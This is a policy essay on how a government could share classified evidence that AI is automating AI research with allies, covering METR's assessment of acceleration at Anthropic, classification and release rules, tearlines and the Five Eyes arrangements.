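# Sharing classified evidence of AI research automation with allies

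## Evidence that AI is automating AI research, and who holds it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering. The systems write code, run experiments and choose what to try next, with less and less direction from people. It matters to governments because each better model could help its makers build the next one sooner, speeding up progress and leaving everyone else less time to react. Researchers call the far end of this process recursive self-improvement, usually meaning that an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached that point, but that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was already speeding up its work.

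A government could receive a credible warning that AI is automating AI research from a domestic company, its own testers, or an intelligence agency watching a laboratory abroad. It may want its closest allies to believe the warning before it asks them to do something costly, such as restricting chip sales, and it must then decide what to show them. No government is publicly known to have shared classified evidence of AI research automation with an ally, so predictions about how it would go must rely on partly similar cases, such as shared nuclear secrets, shared intelligence before wars, and shared tests of AI models.

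A government's evidence that AI is automating AI research could come from tests on AI models, records of how a laboratory uses AI in its own work, or measurements of how fast a laboratory's models are improving.

### Test results

In a capability test, an examiner gives a model a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and records whether the model succeeds. Examiners often rate tasks by how long a skilled person would take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

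The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has examined more than 30 of the most capable models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person an hour or more rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% in mid-2025. The institute also tests models on simplified versions of AI research tasks. The report's figures cover models released up to October 2025, and newer ones are stronger.

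Such tests leave out much of what research involves. AISI's software tasks are well scoped, but researchers must often decide which question deserves a month of work or whether a surprising result is real. In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

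Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced models, did not consider its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Anthropic had met a similar problem by February 2026, when its models scored so near the top on most of its tests of autonomous work that the results were no longer very informative. The company therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models automating research was very low, but in May METR (2026) judged that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

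Even a perfect test of a model would not show how a laboratory uses it. A laboratory can keep its best model in-house for months and use it for research. A pre-deployment test, which outsiders run before release, may come late in that period.

### Records of AI use inside a laboratory

A laboratory's own records are more direct evidence. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype measure called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less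 than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Other company figures are consistent with this. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, company researchers Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) counted six hours of interactive agent work that month for every hour that employees worked.

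How far an ally should trust Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development depends partly on how the company produced it. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each task, and separate Claude models assigned the level of AI involvement. Anthropic's own models therefore rated the company's work, and outsiders cannot repeat the exercise without the task records.

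The share of work that AI leads is also different from the speedup it produces. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, since people must still supervise. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. The Decoder reported that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Similarly, Wilmers and colleagues found that non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

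### Measurements of the pace of progress

A government will most want to know whether AI progress is speeding up and whether AI is the cause. The most detailed public answer covers only one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing employees and studying data on unreleased models, computing power and AI use. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

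METR's central judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as finding that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to make a model, had not caused the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but was quite unsure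 of that number.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research had been rising for months. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's September system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. This is probably the most awkward fact for a government trying to warn its allies because, as thezvi points out, a person who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has barely changed since 2024, apart from one jump. An ally's analysts could work carefully from public data and tell the government that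 it was mistaken.

They would have other grounds for doubt. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR counts the models of all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees thought that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave those answers very little weight. Self-reports are a poor guide in general. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in value at only 1.4 to 2 times.

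There is also a difference between progress that has sped up and progress that will go on speeding up by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out the condition for the latter. Better algorithms make models more capable for the same amount of computing, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, usually by using up the easy ideas. Economists describe the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. Progress sustains its own acceleration, with the number of researchers and the supply of chips held fixed, if

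(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of capability on new discoveries × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

On existing data, the condition is met only if each one-unit rise in capability on the Epoch index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual rise at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it is strengthening. Two of the paper's nine economists, both at METR, called this calibration very loose in a note published in July (METR 2026), and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calibration also predates METR's findings at Anthropic. On present evidence, then, a laboratory could be moving twice as fast as before without having entered a runaway process, and a warning that confused the two would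 mislead an ally.

### Who holds the evidence, and why it is secret

Companies hold nearly all the evidence that AI is automating AI research, and public knowledge of it depends almost entirely on what CSET calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Cunningham and colleagues listed what the laboratories could measure and publish, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

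Anthropic went further than most in giving METR access, and the outcome is a good guide to what an ally could expect. The company had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that an exact account of what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and could serve rivals as a roadmap. The trade secret here is a way of working rather than a product, so a competitor who understood why Anthropic's research had sped up could use the same methods.

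The public and private versions of a company's evidence can give different impressions. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was less than twofold, and METR read a fuller private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A government with only the public version would have formed a rather different view of the laboratory from a government with the private one.

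Governments hold less evidence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, and AISI does similar work in Britain. What these bodies know depends on what companies let them examine, and a company that disliked how a government used the results could stop cooperating. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how, before such testing began, governments learned of new models only when a company announced them or chose to give notice. Test results contain secrets about both the company's unreleased model and the government's own methods. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

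If a foreign laboratory does not cooperate, the evidence has to come from intelligence agencies, which might intercept messages, recruit someone on the staff, or track purchases of chips and electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have agencies use such methods to locate AI chips. But chips and electricity would reveal little about automation. If METR is right that computing power did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic, an outside observer who tracked only them would probably have missed it. The most useful evidence would come from inside the laboratory, such as a research log or a conversation between managers.

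Evidence of AI research automation taken from a foreign laboratory's logs is a state secret because the laboratory does not know that someone is reading them. Once it finds out, it will cut off the access. The laboratory already knows how it uses AI, so the government sharing the evidence guards the source more closely than the finding itself. American classification rules determine which allies may be told either.

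The government needs a company's consent, or a legal power to act without it, to share evidence that the company supplied in confidence. It needs an agency's permission to share evidence that the agency collected. A company can let an ally's experts into its offices, as Anthropic let METR in, but an agency can hardly let them question its informants.

### Reasons for telling allies, and reasons against

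The main reason to tell allies is that a government can do little about the problem alone. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any restraint requires international verification. Scher and colleagues guess that after an American pause, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt superintelligence development, but milder measures, such as controls on chip exports, also need partners. Barnett notes that a handful of suppliers make the advanced memory and lithography machines on which AI chips depend, and several of them are in allied countries.

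Timing is another reason to share the evidence. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of specialised chips, but only a few are needed to run the finished model. Barnett adds that once a dangerous model exists, a state may never be able to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. An ally that learns of research automation early can secure its data centres and decide what to allow in them, but this knowledge is much less useful after a model has been stolen or released.

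Allies may also improve the evidence. METR and Anthropic's researchers looked at the same material and remained unsure how to interpret it, so a second government with its own test results could correct the first government's mistakes.

Sharing the evidence could also spread the automation that the sender fears. Each additional reader could leak it, and Scher and colleagues list the exposure of sensitive information as a drawback of verifying the agreement they propose. The ally may also respond by speeding up its own work. Barnett thinks the temptation to build models that automate AI research might be especially strong, because their danger may be less apparent than that of models with more immediately dangerous abilities. Companies may share less with their own government if their confidential data is sent abroad. A warning that proves exaggerated will also make the next one harder to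 believe, which is a serious risk when the best estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3.

A government with evidence must also be willing to warn its allies. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI development to slow, President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Bloomberg reported (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). American officials who wanted to alert allies would have had to contradict him.

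These objections apply much more strongly to detailed evidence than to a bare conclusion. METR has published its conclusion about Anthropic, so a government would reveal little by repeating it. But a doubtful ally could not check a bare conclusion, and the details that would persuade that ally could also help a rival or expose a source.

### Three channels and three questions

A government that decides to share this evidence with its allies could build on existing arrangements. Intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already exchange classified reports. Bilateral technology agreements commit governments to work together on named technologies, some of them secret. Under a partnership between the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI, government scientists test AI models and compare what they find.

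Three questions apply to each channel and to the older cases used for comparison. Could the sending government lawfully release the evidence to that ally? Could the ally check the claim with its own people and methods? Did the ally have people with both the security clearance to see the evidence and enough experience of AI research to interpret it? Officials with the right clearance may never have trained a model, and many people who have trained one work for AI companies.

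## How a classified American assessment is released to an ally

American officials decide separately whether they may lawfully release each piece of information in a report. An assessment of AI research might draw on a company's confidential figures, a secret government test and an intercepted phone call, each controlled by a different office. The analysts who write the assessment cannot send it to Britain until all of those offices agree.

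The assessment below is invented to show how this works. Company A and all the numbers are invented too.

> Company A, an American developer, has told the government in confidence that AI agents led 40% of its research work last quarter, up from 15% six months earlier. It puts most of the rise down to a new way of having agents plan experiments. In a classified government test, Company A's unreleased model completed seven of ten research tasks that each take a specialist about two weeks. The best model on sale completed two. In an intercepted call, a manager at a foreign laboratory said that agents now choose most of its training experiments. We judge with moderate confidence that AI is speeding up AI research at both laboratories, and that the foreign laboratory is six to nine months behind Company A.

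### What officials may classify

The basic rules are in Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. It appears to still be in force, since no order replacing it is publicly known.

Under the order, an official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods and scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage a leak could do. Information is Confidential if a leak would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

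The ownership and control condition matters for AI because companies produce most of the evidence. Company A's own research logs are not government information, and an official cannot classify them just because they are alarming. The copy of the figures that Company A gave to an agency is a harder case, because the agency arguably controls it. Officials can certainly classify the assessment they write from those figures. The order also bars them from classifying information to restrain competition, so protecting Company A's lead over its rivals would be a weak reason on its own.

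Each paragraph of a classified report has its own marking, and the whole report carries the strictest one. NOFORN forbids release to any foreigner, while REL TO, followed by a list of countries, allows release to those countries. ORCON, short for originator control, requires readers to get permission from the agency that supplied the information before they pass it on. If the intercept paragraph in the example is NOFORN, the whole assessment is NOFORN until someone removes that paragraph or persuades the agency that supplied it to change the marking.

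### The company's figures

The Trade Secrets Act covers the company's figures whether or not they are classified. A federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and fired. The Act also protects a firm's "style of work", which fits Company A's new way of having agents plan experiments. Telling a British official about that method is a disclosure, just as telling a newspaper would be.

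The agency that received the figures decides whether to release them, within the terms on which the company supplied them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, indicates what such terms might look like. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, under confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order provides for officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers, but it does not mention allied governments.

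In most cases, the agency would have to ask Company A for consent or rely on a law that allows disclosure without it. President Biden's administration issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to demand reports from AI developers. The Act let the president disclose confidential company information after finding that withholding it was contrary to the interest of national defence. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and an agency that overrode a company's objections now would risk losing that company's voluntary cooperation.

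It may be simpler for Company A to send its figures to London itself. Classification rules would not stop it, because the figures in its own files are not classified. It would still have to consider export controls, which apply to some unclassified technical information as well as to goods. The Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls exports of technical data about weapons. Explaining controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even if the conversation is in California.

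These controls would probably not affect a figure such as 40%, which doesn't explain how to build anything. A detailed account of how to train a model is more likely to need a licence, though licences for close allies are generally easier to get. The rules change often. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most powerful closed models, with easier terms for 18 close allies, including Britain, Australia and Japan. Four months later it announced that it would rescind them.

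Company A would probably agree to share the percentages but not the planning method, much as Anthropic published its index but redacted much of METR's evidence. An ally would learn that something had changed at Company A but not what, so it could not judge whether the change would last or whether other laboratories were likely to discover it too.

### The government's test

The agency that ran the test decides who may see the results. If that was an intelligence agency, the main guideline is Intelligence Community Directive 403, which covers the release of classified intelligence to foreign governments. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) describes how the system works in practice. The study, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on more than 35 anonymous interviews with American and allied officials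 and experts.

Under the directive, agencies should share intelligence when doing so is lawful and "clearly in the national interest", and should restrict it no more than necessary. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issues the guidance but does not direct the sharing. Each agency approves the release of its own material because it usually knows best how much damage a leak would do. Agencies interpret the guidance differently, and the Defense Department, which contains half of the 18 American intelligence organisations, also has its own release policies.

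A foreign disclosure officer, who has authority to approve or refuse release, handles the request. Agencies are supposed to answer within seven working days, but an American official told Byman that the process "can be a day, it can be a month". The time depends largely on how many agencies must agree. Sometimes an analyst with little training in disclosure and many other duties makes the decision.

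The testing agency would want to keep the tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. Company A would want to keep its unreleased model's score secret, so an agency could mark the score REL TO (releasable to) Britain and Australia and still have to ask Company A before sending it.

It is also unclear which agency would run such a test. The June order provides for classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A test of whether a model can do AI research would go beyond that. If CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, ran the test, the intelligence directive might not apply, and release would depend on CAISI's agreements with the company and with its British counterpart.

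### The intercept

The intercept is the most sensitive part of the assessment, but it might reach London more easily than the company's figures. The NSA would normally control a report of an intercepted call. Its cooperation with GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is the closest that Byman describes. A senior British official told him that readers in both capitals "seldom know which country generated either the access or the product itself". An official from a Five Eyes country said that sharing often works better at Top Secret than at Secret, because the partners have shared signals intelligence for so long.

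If a single hidden device in the laboratory picked up the call, the NSA might keep the report to a short list of American readers. The directive also distinguishes between disclosure, in which a foreign official sees the material but keeps no copy, and release, in which the foreign government keeps one. The NSA could therefore show a few British officials the transcript in a secure room. They could judge how strong the evidence was, but would have nothing to give their own AI specialists to study.

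The intercept is also the only part of the assessment that a published presidential instruction on sharing with allies clearly covers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, and told the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for working with allies and sharing the findings "as appropriate". Many of the memorandum's other tasks have deadlines of 90 or 120 days, but the strategy has none. The instruction does not cover findings about American laboratories, the source of almost all public evidence of research automation.

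### The analysts' judgement

The judgement is harder to release than it looks. It names no source and describes no method, but analysts who use classified material must carry its markings over to whatever they write from it. The estimate that the foreign laboratory is six to nine months behind rests on the company's figures, the test and the intercept, so whoever controls any of these can object to its release. According to Byman, a single agency used to be able to let a cleared foreign official read a report, but when several agencies work together, each now has a say and the strictest rules tend to apply.

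Byman found that forward-looking intelligence, including some long-term assessments, is often marked NOFORN, meaning it cannot be released to foreign nationals. A warning that AI research is accelerating is a forecast, meant to get allies to act before the consequences are obvious. Officials would be under more pressure to share an intercept about an attack planned for next week.

The table gives a rough estimate of what would arrive if every office followed the ordinary rules and no senior official stepped in.

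| Part of the assessment | London | Canberra | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company figures | The percentages, if Company A agrees | The percentages, if Company A agrees | Probably nothing, unless Company A sends them itself |
| Government test | The score and perhaps a description of the tasks | The score | A statement that unreleased models do better than those on sale |
| Intercept | The report, and possibly a look at the transcript | The report | The main point, with no hint of the source |
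| Judgement | The full text, perhaps without the gap in months | The full text, perhaps without the gap in months | A shortened version |

Tokyo would get less because Japan is outside the Five Eyes and has weak signals intelligence of its own. Byman also reports that Japan has few terminals for receiving American intelligence, and that its five main intelligence agencies often do not share with one another. But its access has been improving. Americans using the Pentagon's secure network can now mark a document as releasable to Japan from a drop-down menu. Japan also belongs to the Framework Intelligence Group, a group of 14 countries that receives some intelligence at Secret level, but the intercept would probably be classified higher.

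### What a tearline leaves out

An agency that will not release a report can still write a tearline, a less sensitive summary that other governments may see. A tearline for the invented assessment might read:

> AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research at some leading laboratories, including at least one outside the United States. US analysts judge with moderate confidence that this is speeding up progress.

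Both sentences are accurate, and a minister could read them in ten seconds. But a Japanese official could reasonably reply that newspapers have already reported this. Anthropic's public evidence is more detailed.

The version released to the ally omits the comparison between Company A's unreleased model and the best model on sale, which is probably the most serious loss. In the classified assessment, the unreleased model completes seven tasks, compared with two for the public model. Without that comparison, an ally whose analysts have studied only released models has no reason to change its mind.

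The tearline also omits how much faster research has become. The low and high ends of METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 and 3, might call for very different policies. "Moderate confidence" describes how sure the analysts are, not how large they think the speed-up is.

Leaving out the sources can make an ally too confident. If Company A has separately given the same figures to AISI, a British analyst who reads both AISI's report and the American tearline may think that two governments have reached the same conclusion independently, when both are relying on one company's account of itself. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, and they usually guard against it by finding out where each claim came from.

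An ally may also question how Washington chose which sentences to release. Byman reports that some South Korean analysts fear that Washington shares only the intelligence that supports its preferred policies. Some in South Korea claim that it knowingly passed on false information that North Korea, rather than Pakistan, had sold nuclear material to Libya. Whether or not they are right, South Korea's limited satellite imagery and signals intelligence made it hard for the country to challenge American findings. Japan would have similar difficulty challenging a tearline about a laboratory that it cannot observe.

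The writer could improve the tearline by adding that the judgement rests on a developer's figures, a government test and intelligence reporting, and by giving the speed-up as a range. The ally would then know how many kinds of evidence support the judgement without learning the planning method or the laboratory's name. Each addition needs approval from the office that controls the information, so a more useful tearline takes longer to produce. Agencies could save time by drafting the releasable version along with the original instead of waiting for an ally to ask.

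### What the receiving government must do

The United States has agreements with Britain, Australia and Japan on protecting classified information. Such agreements typically require the receiving government to protect the material about as well as the sender does, show it only to cleared people who need it for their work, and use it only for the agreed purpose. The receiving government must also get the sender's permission before giving the material to anyone else, a requirement often called the third-party rule.

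National laws support these promises. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for an official to make a damaging disclosure of confidential information from another state. Australia's freedom of information law exempts material that a foreign government supplied in confidence. In Japan, a 2013 law allows up to ten years in prison for an official who leaks a specially designated secret.

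The third-party rule exists because only the sender knows what damage a leak would do. A British official reading a report about the foreign laboratory may not know that the source was one employee's phone, and so cannot tell which detail would expose it. The sender also agreed to trust one government, and that government might share the report with others whose security is weaker.

Under the rule, London could not send the American assessment to Tokyo or quote it in Parliament to justify new limits on chip exports. If Washington had released it only to GCHQ, GCHQ might need permission even to show it to AISI's scientists. London and Tokyo could not check with each other whether they had received the same account. Byman reports that countries with no agreement between them must often relay intelligence through Washington.

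Courts can also put pressure on the rule. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The Foreign Secretary had argued that publication would harm intelligence sharing with Washington. The court ruled against him partly because an American judge had already described the treatment in public. The Justice and Security Act 2013 later restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures.

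Americans have broken the same rule. In 2017, President Trump disclosed Israeli intelligence about Syria, and American media published sensitive British intelligence that had leaked in the United States. Byman notes that both episodes angered partners and raised doubts about American reliability, although cooperation generally recovers after such leaks. Britain might hesitate to send Washington its own evidence about a laboratory if it expected similar disclosures.

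### Does the system hold back too much?

Critics argue that the system withholds much that could safely be shared. A former senior American official told Byman that there is "wild overclassification" and that the United States no longer knows which of its secrets matter most. Officials risk punishment for sharing too much but almost nothing for sharing too little, so a busy analyst has good reason to mark a document NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals). Senior officials regularly call for more sharing, but little changes. One foreign officer said that information his service had given to the Five Eyes later came back marked NOFORN.

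Byman's evidence for this is mostly anonymous testimony, and he says his questions often focused on problems. Most of his interviewees also stressed the value of American sharing, and he acknowledges that nobody can measure the harm from what was never shared. Still, the complaints come from American as well as foreign officials, and the incentives they describe would limit sharing even if everyone involved wanted to help allies.

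Those who protect sources reply that a leak can get an informant killed or ruin a system that cost billions of dollars. China and Russia are much better at penetrating Western governments than the terrorist groups that drove the expansion of sharing after 2001. Every Five Eyes member has had serious security lapses, and Byman accepts that sharing more will mean losing more secrets. Leaks can also lead agencies to share less, even with partners who weren't responsible. If an agency releases one AI report and it leaks, later reports could therefore be harder to release.

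In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room at the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The complaint alleges that staff used the room to discuss proprietary research and dealings with governments. The charge is unproven, but it supports companies' claim that people will go to great lengths to learn how they work. Companies also have reason for secrecy because they cannot take back a research method once a competitor knows it.

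In the invented assessment, these replies are strongest for the planning method and for anything that would identify the source of the intercept. They are much weaker for the percentages, the test score and the judgement. An ally learns a good deal from the number 40, while a rival learns little. Officials could therefore release much more of the evidence without giving away its most dangerous parts, if they separated those parts early and Company A agreed.

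Byman recommends using NOFORN less often with allies outside the Five Eyes. He would also give countries such as Japan and Germany high-level access on a limited set of issues that policymakers approve in advance. AI research automation would be a natural candidate. But he suggests building trust by first sharing more on low-risk subjects such as climate security, and evidence from inside AI laboratories would be risky to share.

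### Who coordinates American policy

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the official best placed to change these habits. On 4 October 2026 President Trump put him in charge of a new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", so when an ally reads the term in an American document, it may not mean a system smarter than people.

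Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The list does not name AI research automation, though the last subject could cover it.

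The force's work so far has mainly concerned companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among its leaders, is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches and other problems. The force is considering making these reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), although its members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting. Mandatory reports could give officials evidence that companies now provide voluntarily. The confidentiality terms in the new rules would determine whether officials could share that evidence with allies.

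The most recent known meeting, on 3 December, was with companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. If the auditors look at how companies use AI in research, their findings would be valuable to an ally, but the reported commitments do not include sharing them with foreign governments.

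Neither Clayton nor the force is publicly known to have said anything since October about sharing evidence with allies. In a television interview on 16 October, he spoke about espionage and staying ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Allies may be getting less patient. According to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026), they are reassessing their intelligence needs and moving towards greater autonomy.

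Clayton's two jobs give him influence over both the intelligence agencies and the government's dealings with AI companies, but he has limited power over release. His office writes the guidance on sharing intelligence, though each agency decides whether to release its own reports, and he cannot waive the Trade Secrets Act for Company A. The June memorandum makes the Secretary of State responsible for the strategy for sharing findings with allies, and the State Department is not publicly known to have produced one.

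## Five Eyes and its June 2026 warning on frontier AI

Five Eyes members already exchange secret material every day, even without a new State Department strategy. They share intercepted communications by default under a 1946 agreement. But an agency needs separate approval to share its conclusions about what the intercepts mean, such as a finding that AI is automating AI research.

### The 1946 agreement

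Britain and the United States worked together on signals intelligence during the Second World War and signed an agreement to continue on 5 March 1946. They first called it BRUSA and later UKUSA. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), the press release for the first publication of the early papers. Each side had promised to keep the agreement's existence secret.

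The clearest statement of the terms is a revision that the NSA and GCHQ informally agreed in 1956. It is in the same file as the London Signals Intelligence Board's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955). No later version is public, so the present rules may differ. Under the 1956 text, the two sides exchange, "continuously, currently, and without request", the messages they intercept, the codes they break, their translations, and what they learn about how foreign communications are organised. One side can exclude a piece of work only if the other agrees.

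The rule for methods, such as how an agency broke a cipher, is looser. Either side may decide on its own to withhold a method, but it must tell the other side and describe the method well enough to convey its significance.

The agreement covers foreign communications, and its definition of a foreign country excludes the United States and the Commonwealth. The agencies could routinely share an intercepted call between managers at a Chinese AI laboratory, but the agreement does not entitle GCHQ to information about what happens inside an American one. AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* described the pact as a deal not to spy on one another, and Byman reports a similar understanding among all five members. Evidence about American companies therefore falls outside the channel where sharing is easiest.

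The agreement also forbids either side to pass intercepted information to anyone who will exploit it commercially, unless the other side consents. This restriction matters because the people best able to interpret a foreign laboratory's research log often work for its competitors. If GCHQ wanted an engineer from a British AI company to read a log that the NSA had intercepted, it would probably need the NSA's consent, and the NSA would have reason to worry about what the engineer's employer might learn.

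### Shared work and shared staff

The NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British Comint Agreement* compares the partners' working arrangements of 1946 with those of 1948. From the start, each side kept liaison staff at the other's centre. In 1948 the two sides added an informal division of tasks, under which one agency could take on a task for both and send the other the results, by radio if necessary. The drafters avoided fixed commitments because either agency might have to change its priorities, but an agency that dropped a task had to warn its partner as soon as possible.

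The modern partnership still works in much the same way. According to Byman, the five countries exchange liaison officers, staff many important facilities together, run joint operations and hand work from one time zone to the next so it continues around the clock. Each country concentrates on part of the world. Australia, for example, covers South and East Asia, and New Zealand covers the South Pacific and Southeast Asia. An Australian defence study found that the United States relied on Australia for all signals intelligence in Australia's main region and did not duplicate the work.

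This saves a great deal of money and effort, but independent verification requires some duplication. An ally that has left a region to its partner has no intercepts to compare with the partner's. Australia might well have good sources on a Chinese laboratory while Britain or Canada had none. The partners also depend heavily on Washington for intelligence. Byman cites a 2017 report that the United States provided 90% of the intelligence shared with Australia through Five Eyes.

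Sharing raw material makes up for some of this. A former intelligence official told Byman that it lets agencies "check each other's homework". British linguists can check a translation against an American recording, which they could not do with a summary. This would test the American interpretation of the call, but the linguists would still have only one source.

### Why assessments are different

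The 1956 text covers only communications intelligence, so an assessment that also uses a company's figures or a government test goes beyond it. The Five Eyes countries share assessments and have common terms and procedures for classifying them. But American assessments need approval for release, and nobody has to tell an ally that one exists.

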